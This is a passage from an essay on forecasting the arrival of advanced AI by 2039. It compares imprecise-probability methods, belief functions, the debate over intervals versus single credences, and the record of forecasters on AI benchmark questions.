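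For the 2039 system, we have 70 failures and no successes. With s = 1, the chance of success in the next year is between 0 and 1/71. Counting the one imaginary trial as a success gives the upper probability of success within thirteen years, which is 13/83, or 15.7%. This is also the ceiling of Davidson's formula. With s = 2, the lowest chance of thirteen more failures is (70 × 71)/(83 × 84), so the upper probability rises to 28.7%.

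The lower probability is zero in both cases. The set contains priors in which almost all the imaginary trials were failures, so after any number of real failures, some prior in the set still gives success a probability as close to zero as we like. One success would raise the lower bound above zero, as the red marble did. But here the first success is the arrival of the system itself, so the lower bound is uninformative until then.

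An analyst who finds this unhelpful can restrict the share of imaginary successes. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, mentions versions that limit both the share and the prior strength. If s is 1 and the share lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the interval for 2039 becomes 1.7–14.2%. The new lower bound comes from the restriction, though, and the 70 failures can't justify it.

The choice of s also matters, since moving from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the upper probability. For a single trial, s is the number of real observations needed to cut the width of the interval from 1 to 1/2. One failure makes success look almost impossible if s is close to zero, while the interval hardly narrows if s is very large. Bernard suggests 1 or 2, and supports a value of at least 1 with the example of an experiment with eight successes and two failures. Standard tests and priors give figures from 1.1%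 to 5.5% for whether the true success rate could be 50% or less, and the imprecise model with s at 1 gives exactly that range. This is a good reason to use the model when conventions conflict, but it doesn't settle how strong a prior about AGI should be.

### Fixing only part of a prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a similar problem. They often need to show that failures are extremely rare, which can take an impractical amount of testing. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a RAND study found that autonomous cars would have to drive about 5 billion miles to demonstrate a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. Earlier experience with the design could reduce the testing needed, but nobody can honestly state a complete prior over failure rates, so the engineers start from the few things they are willing to assert.

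*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes what engineers might realistically know about a failure rate: how confident they are that it is below some level, and the lowest it could be. Conservative Bayesian inference takes the least favourable result across all priors that fit these statements.

Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a program fails no more than once in 10,000 runs. They want to claim that it fails no more than once in 1,000, and they have just completed 1,000 runs without a failure. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at one failure in 10,000, the worst rate it allows. It puts the other 10% just above one in 1,000, where a clean test is as likely as it can be for a program that doesn't meet the claim. The engineers' confidence in the claim is then

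(0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) / (0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) = 95.7%

Every other prior that fits their statement gives at least this much confidence. They would have reached 95% after about 830 runs without a failure, while a standard test that ignores prior confidence needs about 3,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* argues that the method's caution is justified because a complete prior can contain unnoticed optimistic assumptions.

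The same approach works for the 2039 question if we assume, for simplicity, that the chance of success is the same every year. Suppose an analyst will say only that this chance is at least 0.1%, and that before seeing the 70 failures they would have been 90% confident it was at most 1%. The resulting interval is 1.3–12.8%.

The lower bound comes from a prior that puts the 90% at a yearly chance of 0.1% and the remaining 10% close to 100%, which the failures have ruled out. The upper bound comes from a prior that puts the 90% at 1% a year and the remaining 10% at about 2.3%. A yearly chance well above 2.3% would make success by 2039 more likely, but it would also make 70 failures so improbable that updating on them would remove almost all of its weight. Without the minimum of 0.1%, the lower bound would again be zero.

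With this method, the analyst needs to defend only two statements. But the bounds depend heavily on the assumption of a constant yearly chance, and AI research in 2026 has little in common with AI research in 1960. Engineers face a similar problem when a vehicle's software changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work that applies safety evidence from the old version to the new one by assuming that the new one is an improvement. An AI forecaster who assumes that research methods have improved should likewise give the early failures less weight, which would raise the upper bound.

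### Updating every prior at once

When new evidence arrives, the analyst applies Bayes' rule to each prior in the set separately. Suppose everyone agrees that a piece of evidence has a Bayes factor of 5. The lowest prior has odds of 13 to 1,069, which become 65 to 1,069, a probability of 5.7%. The highest has odds of 13 to 71, which become 65 to 71, or 47.8%. The table shows the effect of weaker and stronger evidence on all four priors.

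| First-trial probability | Prior | Bayes factor 5 | Bayes factor 21 | Bayes factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.2% | 5.7% | 20.3% | 92.4% |
| 1/300 | 3.4% | 15.0% | 42.5% | 97.2% |
| 1/100 | 7.1% | 27.8% | 61.8% | 98.7% |
| 1/2 | 15.5% | 47.8% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| **Width in percentage points** | **14.3** | **42.1** | **59.0** | **7.1** |

People who agree about the evidence can therefore end up further apart in percentage points than they were before. The highest odds are still about 15 times the lowest in every column, because the evidence multiplies both by the same factor. On a log-odds scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the interval moves upwards and keeps a width of about 2.7. A Bayes factor of 1,000 would bring everyone close to 100%, but that is far more than anyone can claim for current trends in AI. With moderate evidence, people who start with different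 priors will still reach different answers.

The interval widens further if the strength of the evidence is also in dispute. If the Bayes factor could be anything from 2 to 8, the posterior probability ranges from 2.4% to 59.4%.

A lower bound of zero doesn't move. With a Bayes factor of 5, Walley's interval of 0–15.7% becomes 0–48.1%. If the starting interval is 0–100%, it stays at 0–100% whatever the evidence, because for any final probability there is some prior that leads to it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. It didn't trouble Walley, who thought that making no assumptions gave a trivial model, suited to complete ignorance and of little practical use, and that assuming only slightly more can give reasonable results. For the 2039 question, the analyst has to commit to a minimum above zero before evidence can raise the lower bound.

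Another solution is to drop priors that predicted the evidence badly. Under the four priors in the table, the chance in 1956 of 70 straight failures was 93.5%, 81.0%, 58.6% and, for Laplace's, 1.4%. If analysts had given all four equal weight in 1956, Laplace's prior would now have less than 1% of the weight. But updating each prior separately keeps Laplace's in the set, and it still determines the upper bound. An analyst who removed every prior that gave the failures less than a 5% chance would report 1.2–7.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this kind of rule as a possible response to belief inertia, but says that it needs more work. Choosing the cut-off also takes judgement, but it seems better to make that judgement openly than to let a prior with such a poor record set the upper bound.

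### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends a different pair of numbers for AI risk, called Belief and Plausibility. They come from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn's example is a die with one star and two blanks showing and three faces hidden. The Belief that the next throw will show a star is 1/6, and the Plausibility is 4/6.

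Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty for, certainty against, and ignorance. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, 1/6, and Plausibility is the first plus the third, 4/6. Here they are also the lower and upper probability, since the die has at least one star and at most four.

The triplet is useful when the evidence is about a source and not directly about the claim. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives the jury a Belief of 80% in his guilt but not a Belief of 20% in his innocence, because an unreliable witness can accuse the right man by accident. The same reasoning could apply to an AI engineer who announces that the 2039 system is certain to arrive.

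Lohn argues that experts should rate the strength of the evidence on each side separately, because a single probability can hide where they disagree. In a debate organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, which is 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have had the same Belief, meaning that they agreed about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagreed about the evidence against it. For example, the sceptics' triplet might have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998].

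Lohn converts these triplets to probabilities by dividing the certainty for an outcome by the total certainty for and against it, which leaves out ignorance. For the die, this gives 1/3. If the groups had split their ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the same triplets would give probabilities of 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the worried group. The example shows that equal Beliefs are possible, but only for people who convert ignorance into probability in a particular way. It would be worth asking experts the additional questions to find out whether they do.

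### Combining two experts

Lohn then combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result depends on what they mean by the rest. If the remaining 85% and 80% are certainty that no catastrophe will happen, we multiply the experts' numbers to see how far they agree:

- Both support a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

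Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Plausibility is also 4.2% because there is no ignorance. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 3% and Plausibility rises to 32%.

The table adds two ways to interpret the experts. In the middle row, the remaining 85% and 80% count as ignorance. In the last row, the experts claim certainty about both outcomes, but the analyst considers them only 30% reliable and so moves 70% of each triplet to ignorance.

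| Meaning of the experts' answers | Dempster's rule: Belief, Plausibility | Yager's rule: Belief, Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2%, 4.2% | 3%, 32% |
| The rest is ignorance | 32%, 100% | 32%, 100% |
| Certainty about both, but 30% reliable | 7.8%, 58% | 7.6%, 59% |

In the middle row, the experts support each other and have no evidence on the other side, so their combined Belief rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, higher than either had alone. Ten experts with a Belief of 15% each would reach 80%. That figure makes sense if each expert has separate evidence, but it would be badly wrong if all ten had read the same report. Lohn warns that both rules are meant for independent experts, which makes them a poor fit for AI researchers who mostly follow the same news and benchmarks.

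### Zadeh's and Pearl's objections

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can have paradoxical results, and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Zadeh's best-known objection is to how Dempster's rule handles strong conflict. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that the 2039 system will arrive before 2030 and gives the remaining 1% to the 2030s. Another is 99% certain that it won't arrive by the end of 2039 and also gives 1% to the 2030s. Both consider arrival in the 2030s very unlikely, but Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 100% because it is the only outcome that neither expert has ruled out. Their combined weight on that outcome is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict.

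Yager's rule handles this better, giving arrival in the 2030s a Belief of 0.01% and counting the rest as ignorance. Dempster's rule can fairly be defended by blaming the inputs, since each expert claimed that the other's favourite outcome was impossible. If the analyst considers both experts 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives arrival in the 2030s a Belief of about 1%. A small change in the assumed reliability can therefore move the answer from 100% to 1%.

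Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, liked the theory as a language for describing evidence. He objected to using it to represent incomplete knowledge, partly because it can break ordinary reasoning by cases. For example, suppose we toss a fair coin to guess whether the 2039 system will arrive, with heads for yes and tails for no. If we suppose that the system will arrive, the Belief and Plausibility that the guess is right are both 50%. They are also both 50% if we suppose that it won't, so they should be 50% even for someone with no evidence about the system. But for that person the theory gives a Belief of 0% and a Plausibility of 100%, because neither heads nor tails is evidence that the guess is correct.

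The interval between Belief and Plausibility can also exclude the probability that a reasonable person would reach. When no mass is assigned to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same result as Bayes' rule for someone whose starting credence was 50%. To such a person, expert estimates of 15% and 20% are both evidence against a catastrophe, so they combine to 4.2%, which is lower than either. But if everyone started at 5%, and each expert moved up to 15% or 20% after seeing separate evidence, then both estimates are evidence for a catastrophe. Their Bayes factors are about 3.4 and 4.8, and together they raise the probability to 46%. This is more than ten times the Plausibility from Dempster's rule and also above the 32% from Yager's.

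## Whether an interval is better than a best guess

An analyst who starts from the four first-trial probabilities and accepts a Bayes factor of 5 can report a probability of 5.7–47.8% for the 2039 system, or pick one number from that range, such as 20%. It isn't clear that the evidence supports a single number, though most people who have to plan for the system would probably prefer one.

### The case for an interval

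The argument for intervals has three premises:

1. Someone whose credence is exactly 20% considers the 2039 system more likely than an event they put at 19%, and less likely than one they put at 21%.
2. The evidence about the system is too thin to support such fine distinctions.
3. People shouldn't make distinctions that their evidence doesn't support.

If all three are true, a credence in the system should be a range that covers every number the evidence can't tell apart.

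Elga (2010) rejects this conclusion in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives a good example of the kind of evidence that motivates it. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Answers of 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary, and a faster computer wouldn't help. Having little evidence isn't enough to cause this problem. We know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly the right answer.

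The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni applies the argument to AI forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is choosing a median for an input to a model and hesitates between 40 and 50. If they have no reason to prefer either, or have reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them, DiGiovanni thinks they should keep the whole range from 40 to 50. They can still rule out some numbers. For example, DiGiovanni trusts his own sense that AI is moving too fast for a median AGI date of 2060, because he has read a lot of research on the subject, but he wouldn't trust the same hunch in a newcomer.

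DiGiovanni objects to giving an exact median, such as 2045, for the arrival of AGI. A wide spread of dates doesn't answer this objection, because a forecaster who thinks AGI might arrive in any year from 2028 to 2100 can still give 2045 as the exact median.

In an online exchange about *AI 2027*, DiGiovanni argued that intervals should get wider as events become less precedented, because intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produces them, and people who forecast AGI get almost no feedback on AGI itself. A critic replied that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unprecedented events. DiGiovanni answered that this shows people can forecast some things with some precision, but not how much of that precision carries over to AGI. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that nobody can pin down the inputs precisely, but valued exact numbers because they communicate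 the group's reasoning clearly. DiGiovanni thought a range would be more transparent.

His rule doesn't determine how wide the interval should be, and he admits he has no exact guidelines. If nobody can tell 19% from 21%, nobody can tell a lower bound of 5.7% from one of 5% either. Someone who gives an interval can call its ends approximate, but a forecaster who gives a single number can also call it approximate by saying "about 20%".

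Elga also points out that two people with the same evidence might reasonably hold different credences, such as 15% and 25%, as long as each has a single number. This weakens the third premise, because a forecaster can choose 20% without claiming that the evidence rules out 21%. But a government that relies on the forecast may want to know that 15% and 25% were equally reasonable.

### Probabilities as a basis for policy

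Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of existential risk from AI at all. They argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom, for example by restricting open AI models, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar cases, but there are none for human extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can combine observation with theory, using the frequency of small asteroid strikes to estimate how often large ones happen, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The only remaining way is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, backed by a track record.

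Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether someone is good at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster scores better. This assumes that they forecast different events, so luck affects their scores separately. If they forecast the same events, about 80,000 would be enough, including about 800 with true probabilities below 1%. Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If someone correctly gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens, so a record with no events would suggest that the estimates were too high. Skill at forecasting other rare events would still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

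A product manager at Metaculus replied that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a judgement about probabilities. The product manager also argued that numbers make changes of opinion visible. Metaculus's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. That question was settled within months, so the example is much stronger support for giving probabilities to unusual events than for giving them to extinction.

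Their argument applies only partly to the 2039 question. They accept forecasts of AI milestones because people can build a relevant track record on them, and their main concern about these forecasts is vague definitions. A probability near 20% also avoids the problem with tiny risks. But their demand for justification is a good reason to publish a range. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. A minister who saw only the median of 3% wouldn't know how much the experts disagreed.

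### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection to intervals is about how people act on them. Let H be any uncertain claim, such as that the 2039 system will arrive. He describes two bets in advance and then offers them one after the other:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| **Bet B** | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| **Both bets** | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Refusing both bets is a mistake, because accepting both pays $5 whatever happens. Anyone with a precise credence will want at least one of the bets, since Bet A is attractive at any credence below 60% and Bet B at any credence above 40%.

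Suppose instead that someone's credence in H is 10–80%. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50 to them, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. If they may refuse any bet that looks bad at some probability in their range, they can refuse A, then refuse B, and miss the guaranteed $5 from taking both. Similarly, someone who holds the 5.7–47.8% interval could refuse to sell a £100 ticket on the 2039 system for £30, then refuse to buy one for £25, and miss a guaranteed £5.

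Elga considers several repairs. The person could bet as if their credence were the midpoint, 45%, but then they would have an exact betting price, which is what the interval was meant to avoid. They could narrow their credence to 60–80% after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet isn't evidence about AI. Or they could plan to accept Bet B if they refuse Bet A. Elga replies that Bet B has the same payoffs whether or not anyone offered Bet A first, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently in the two cases.

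The best answer to Elga is to always pick the option with the best worst case, a rule he had wrongly dismissed. Suppose the person follows this rule and can predict their own later choices. If they accept A, they will accept B too, since adding B turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B and end up with nothing, so they accept A. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that this rule escapes his criticism. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue more generally that his assumptions are too strong and that people with intervals can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

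The rule works only if the person knows that Bet B is coming, but Elga's argument also depends on this, since refusing Bet A isn't obviously a mistake if nobody has mentioned a second bet. A more serious problem, which Elga notes, is that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

### White's coin

Learning something can make an interval wider, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White's coin puzzle is the standard example. Suppose you have a credence of 10–80% that an AI company secretly has a system that can do every office job. An engineer there who knows the answer takes a fair coin and writes the true answer, "we have it" or "we don't", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She paints over the coin's markings, so you can't tell which side is which. Then she tosses it, and it lands with "we have it" facing up.

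Before you looked, your credence in heads was 50%. Seeing the words gives you no information about the system, because they had a 50% chance of coming up whether or not the company has it. But you now know that the coin landed heads if the company has the system and tails if it doesn't, so your credence in heads must match your credence in the system, which is 10–80%. If "we don't" had come up, your credence in heads would have become 20–90%. You could have predicted before looking that your credence in heads would go from exactly 50% to a wide interval.

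Someone with a precise credence of 30% in the system would also change their credence in heads, to 30% or 70% depending on the words. Those two values are equally likely and average 50%, so the person had no reason to move from 50% before looking.

Defenders of intervals can answer that the same is true of every prior in the set, because each prior's two possible credences in heads average 50%. The interval widens because you have learned that the coin's result matches the answer to a question you know little about. This explains the change in belief well, but it doesn't remove the difficulty about choices.

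Suppose you can bet on heads, winning £12 if you are right and losing £10 if you are wrong. Before you look, the bet is worth £1 on average under every prior. After you look, the probability of heads could be as low as 10% or 20%, depending on which side the coin shows, so if you maximise the worst case you will refuse the bet either way. You should therefore be willing to pay almost £1 to decide without looking. The person with a precise estimate of 30% would look, then bet only if the coin showed "we don't", which raises the average value for them from £1 to £2.70.

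### Why no score rewards an honest interval

Proper scoring rules give forecasters a reason to report a precise credence honestly, but they don't work for intervals. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) showed in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no scoring rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities.

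The rain example shows why this is hard. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 60% has a penalty of 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't. If a new rule gives the same two penalties to a report of 50–70%, a forecaster with that interval gains nothing by reporting it instead of 60%. If the rule lowers the penalties for the interval to 0.15 and 0.35, a forecaster whose credence is exactly 60% expects a penalty of 0.23 for reporting the interval and 0.24 for reporting 60%, so they gain by pretending to be less sure than they are. Any other pair of penalties has one of these two faults.

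The philosopher Jim Joyce holds that accuracy is what makes credences rational and that credences can be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the result to argue that he can't keep both views. The best reply is to change the requirements a score must meet. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane offer an alternative for forecasters who follow either of two decision rules, both of which involve maximising the worst case.

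The result also matters less in practice for the 2039 question, whose forecasts nobody can score for thirteen years, than for questions that settle soon, where forecasters earn their reputations. An analyst can check whether events given an interval of 50–70% happen between 50% and 70% of the time, but a forecaster who always gives 0–100% would pass that test.

### Does rounding lose information?

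If small differences between forecasts are mostly noise, rounding the forecasts shouldn't make them less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics, in the tournament where most superforecasters earned their title. They divided the 0% to 100% scale into equal categories, moved each forecast to the middle of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows how much rounding worsened the average score.

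| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their original penalties were small. If an event happens, a forecast of 99% has a penalty of 0.0001, and rounding the forecast to 83.3% raises the penalty to 0.028. On the median question, the superforecasters' losses were 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%.

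A forecast of 20% falls in the second of the seven categories. Rounding forecasts in that category raised the average penalty by 4.3% for everyone and by 16.2% for superforecasters. Their advantage therefore didn't come only from easy questions with answers near 0% or 100%.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many categories each person could use before finer ones stopped making a detectable difference. The average for superforecasters was about 11, which makes each category about nine percentage points wide. The method was deliberately cautious, so their real precision may be better, but the result does not show that anyone can tell 19% from 21%.

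These results are strong evidence against the view that politics is too complex for numerical forecasts, but much weaker evidence about AGI. People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues caution that their data can't show how useful precision is over several years. The forecasters could also learn from how their forecasts turned out and often had similar past events for comparison. Rounding also differs somewhat from holding an interval, because it discards part of a number that someone had a reason to choose. DiGiovanni doubts that people have such reasons when they forecast AGI.

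### Choosing with an interval

Someone who gives a probability as an interval still has to act. Suppose a government puts the probability of the 2039 system at 5.7–47.8% and has four ways to prepare its workforce. The table shows its losses under each in billions of pounds, including the cost of preparing. The last three columns show expected losses at different probabilities.

| Option | System doesn't arrive | System arrives | At 5.7% | At 20% | At 47.8% |
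|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 5.7 | 20.0 | 47.8 |
| Pilot scheme | 5 | 60 | 8.1 | 16.0 | 31.3 |
| National programme | 20 | 30 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 24.8 |
| Emergency programme | 35 | 15 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 25.4 |

With a precise credence of 20%, the government would choose the pilot scheme, which has the lowest expected loss. If it instead chose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the interval, it would choose the national programme. The worst-case figures for the four options are 47.8, 31.3, 24.8 and 33.9, and the national programme's is 24.8.

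This choice depends heavily on the upper end of the interval. If the upper end were 30%, the pilot scheme's worst case would be 21.5 and the national programme's 23, so the government would choose the pilot. The choice would be the same even if the lower end were zero, as in Walley's model. The lower end would matter for an investment that pays off only if the system arrives, because if it were zero, someone who maximises the worst case would never make that investment, however large the payoff.

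The second rule rejects an option only if some other option is better under every prior in the set. Here it removes the emergency programme, which has a higher expected loss than the national programme at any probability below 50%. The other three options survive because doing nothing is best below about 11%, the pilot scheme from there to 33%, and the national programme above that. The rule doesn't choose among them, so the government has to decide on other grounds, such as how easily it could expand a pilot later. This rule is less decisive than the worst-case rule, but its result doesn't depend only on the most pessimistic prior. A person who judges each of Elga's bets separately could still refuse both under this rule, so they would need to compare whole plans instead.

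Researchers could test part of this dispute by repeating the rounding study with ten-year forecasts about new technologies. If rounding still made the forecasts less accurate, defenders of intervals would have less reason to think that the evidence can't support fine distinctions. If rounding made no difference, exact numbers for 2039 would be harder to defend. The study would need about 125 independent questions at each level to show that events rated 25% happen more often than events rated 15%.

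A quicker test would be to give forecasters the same evidence about AGI twice, some months apart, without showing them their earlier answers. If many of them moved from 15% to 30% with no new evidence, that would support DiGiovanni's view that their exact numbers are largely arbitrary. Elga's objection is about choices, so a forecasting test wouldn't settle it. Answering him would require a plausible decision rule that lets people with intervals act differently from people with precise credences, without ever passing up a certain gain or paying to avoid information.

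## Which sources have been accurate, and how far that carries

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. They covered AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group of forecasters gave to four AI results. Three are scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

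| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. But over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

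The four AI results are weaker evidence for the experts than four independent results would be, because better language models were behind all of them. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a probability of 0.2% for the whole set and the superforecasters' would imply 0.003%, a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. In the opposite extreme, any advance big enough to win Olympiad gold would also have produced the three test scores, so the whole set would be as likely as the gold medal alone and the Bayes factor would be 8.6/2.3, or 3.7. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two groups would then end up 79% confident in the experts instead of 98%. The members of each group had also read one another's arguments, so the many superforecasters who missed the same advance didn't make independent mistakes.

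The superforecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 32 times the actual figure. The experts expected even more progress, with medians of $3.50 and 600,000 tonnes. They were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Specialists who expect a lot from the technology they study would produce the same pattern even without any special insight into AI.

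### People against simple rules

Individual forecasters in the tournament didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which suits both rules. On AI test scores, predicting no change would have been badly wrong. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

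Social scientists had similar trouble forecasting trends in their own subjects. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, gave 86 teams just over three years of American data on subjects such as political polarisation and life satisfaction, and asked them to forecast the monthly figures for a year from May 2020. On average, the teams were no more accurate than three simple statistical models, or than 802 members of the public who saw the same data. The teams clearly beat all three models on only one of the 12 subjects. In a second tournament six months later, they beat all three models on five, but only one of the first tournament's top teams was among the winners again. The superforecasters' record of staying ahead for several years is therefore unusual.

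The pandemic made that year hard to predict, but the teams that used simpler models and past data still did better. For AI, this supports starting from a trend and departing from it only for a specific reason. It doesn't show which trend to use, and for the 2039 system that choice matters more than anything else in the calculation.

### Metaculus against experts and superforecasters

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, made the most direct comparison between a platform and other forecasters. In 2021, he commissioned AI forecasts through another platform, Hypermind. Its forecasters predicted that the best MATH score in mid-2022 would be 12.7%, and it was 50.3%. He then published his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranks the results on MATH and MMLU from best to worst:

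1. Metaculus and Steinhardt himself, about equal
2. AI experts in the 2022 tournament
3. superforecasters in the 2022 tournament
4. Hypermind's forecasters

Metaculus did well here, but the ranking rests on only two tests, and Steinhardt, who made it, was one of the forecasters ranked. The tournament had asked about 2024 instead of 2023, so he judged its participants by Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024. That forecast gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would be above the experts'. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, both figures should have been near 5%. Because Metaculus's own forecast was the standard, this comparison isn't independent evidence that Metaculus was more accurate than either group. The tournament's results later confirmed that the experts had done better than the superforecasters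 on both tests, but they don't show how either group compares with Metaculus.

Some of the experts' advantage may have come from hearing about recent results sooner. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. In July 2022, around the time they were answering, a system called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have known about Minerva in time. Knowing this helps with a forecast two years ahead, but hardly at all with one thirteen years ahead, since everyone soon hears the same news.

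Confidentiality can also keep the best-informed people out of a forecast. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did and didn't forecast that question. The same person recalled that, the year before, Hypermind's software had limited how widely people could spread their forecasts, which may explain part of Hypermind's poor result.

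Metaculus also has an older record on AI, from a 2019 tournament it ran with the AI Index on 100 questions chosen for their value to policymakers. Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus reports in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) that the tournament's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.146, though many questions were still open. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. But if only 18% of the events had happened, always saying 18% would have scored about the same as Metaculus, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how many happened.

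These comparisons don't include Polymarket or Kalshi, so the case for real-money markets on AI has to rest on their record with elections and other events that settle quickly.

### Newer forecasts of AI progress

LEAP's experts have also been too cautious about test scores. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss looks smaller as a count of problems. A reader pointed out that the test had 15, so the experts expected about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five. Earlier models had together already solved three.

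Two other LEAP forecasts, on METR's time horizon and on ForecastBench, also look too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one AI system already ranks above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's questions from prediction platforms. As with the four tournament results, faster progress in a few companies' models would make all of these forecasts too low at once.

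People who expected fast AI progress forecast AI test results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them with a few years' experience in AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

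| Forecast | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
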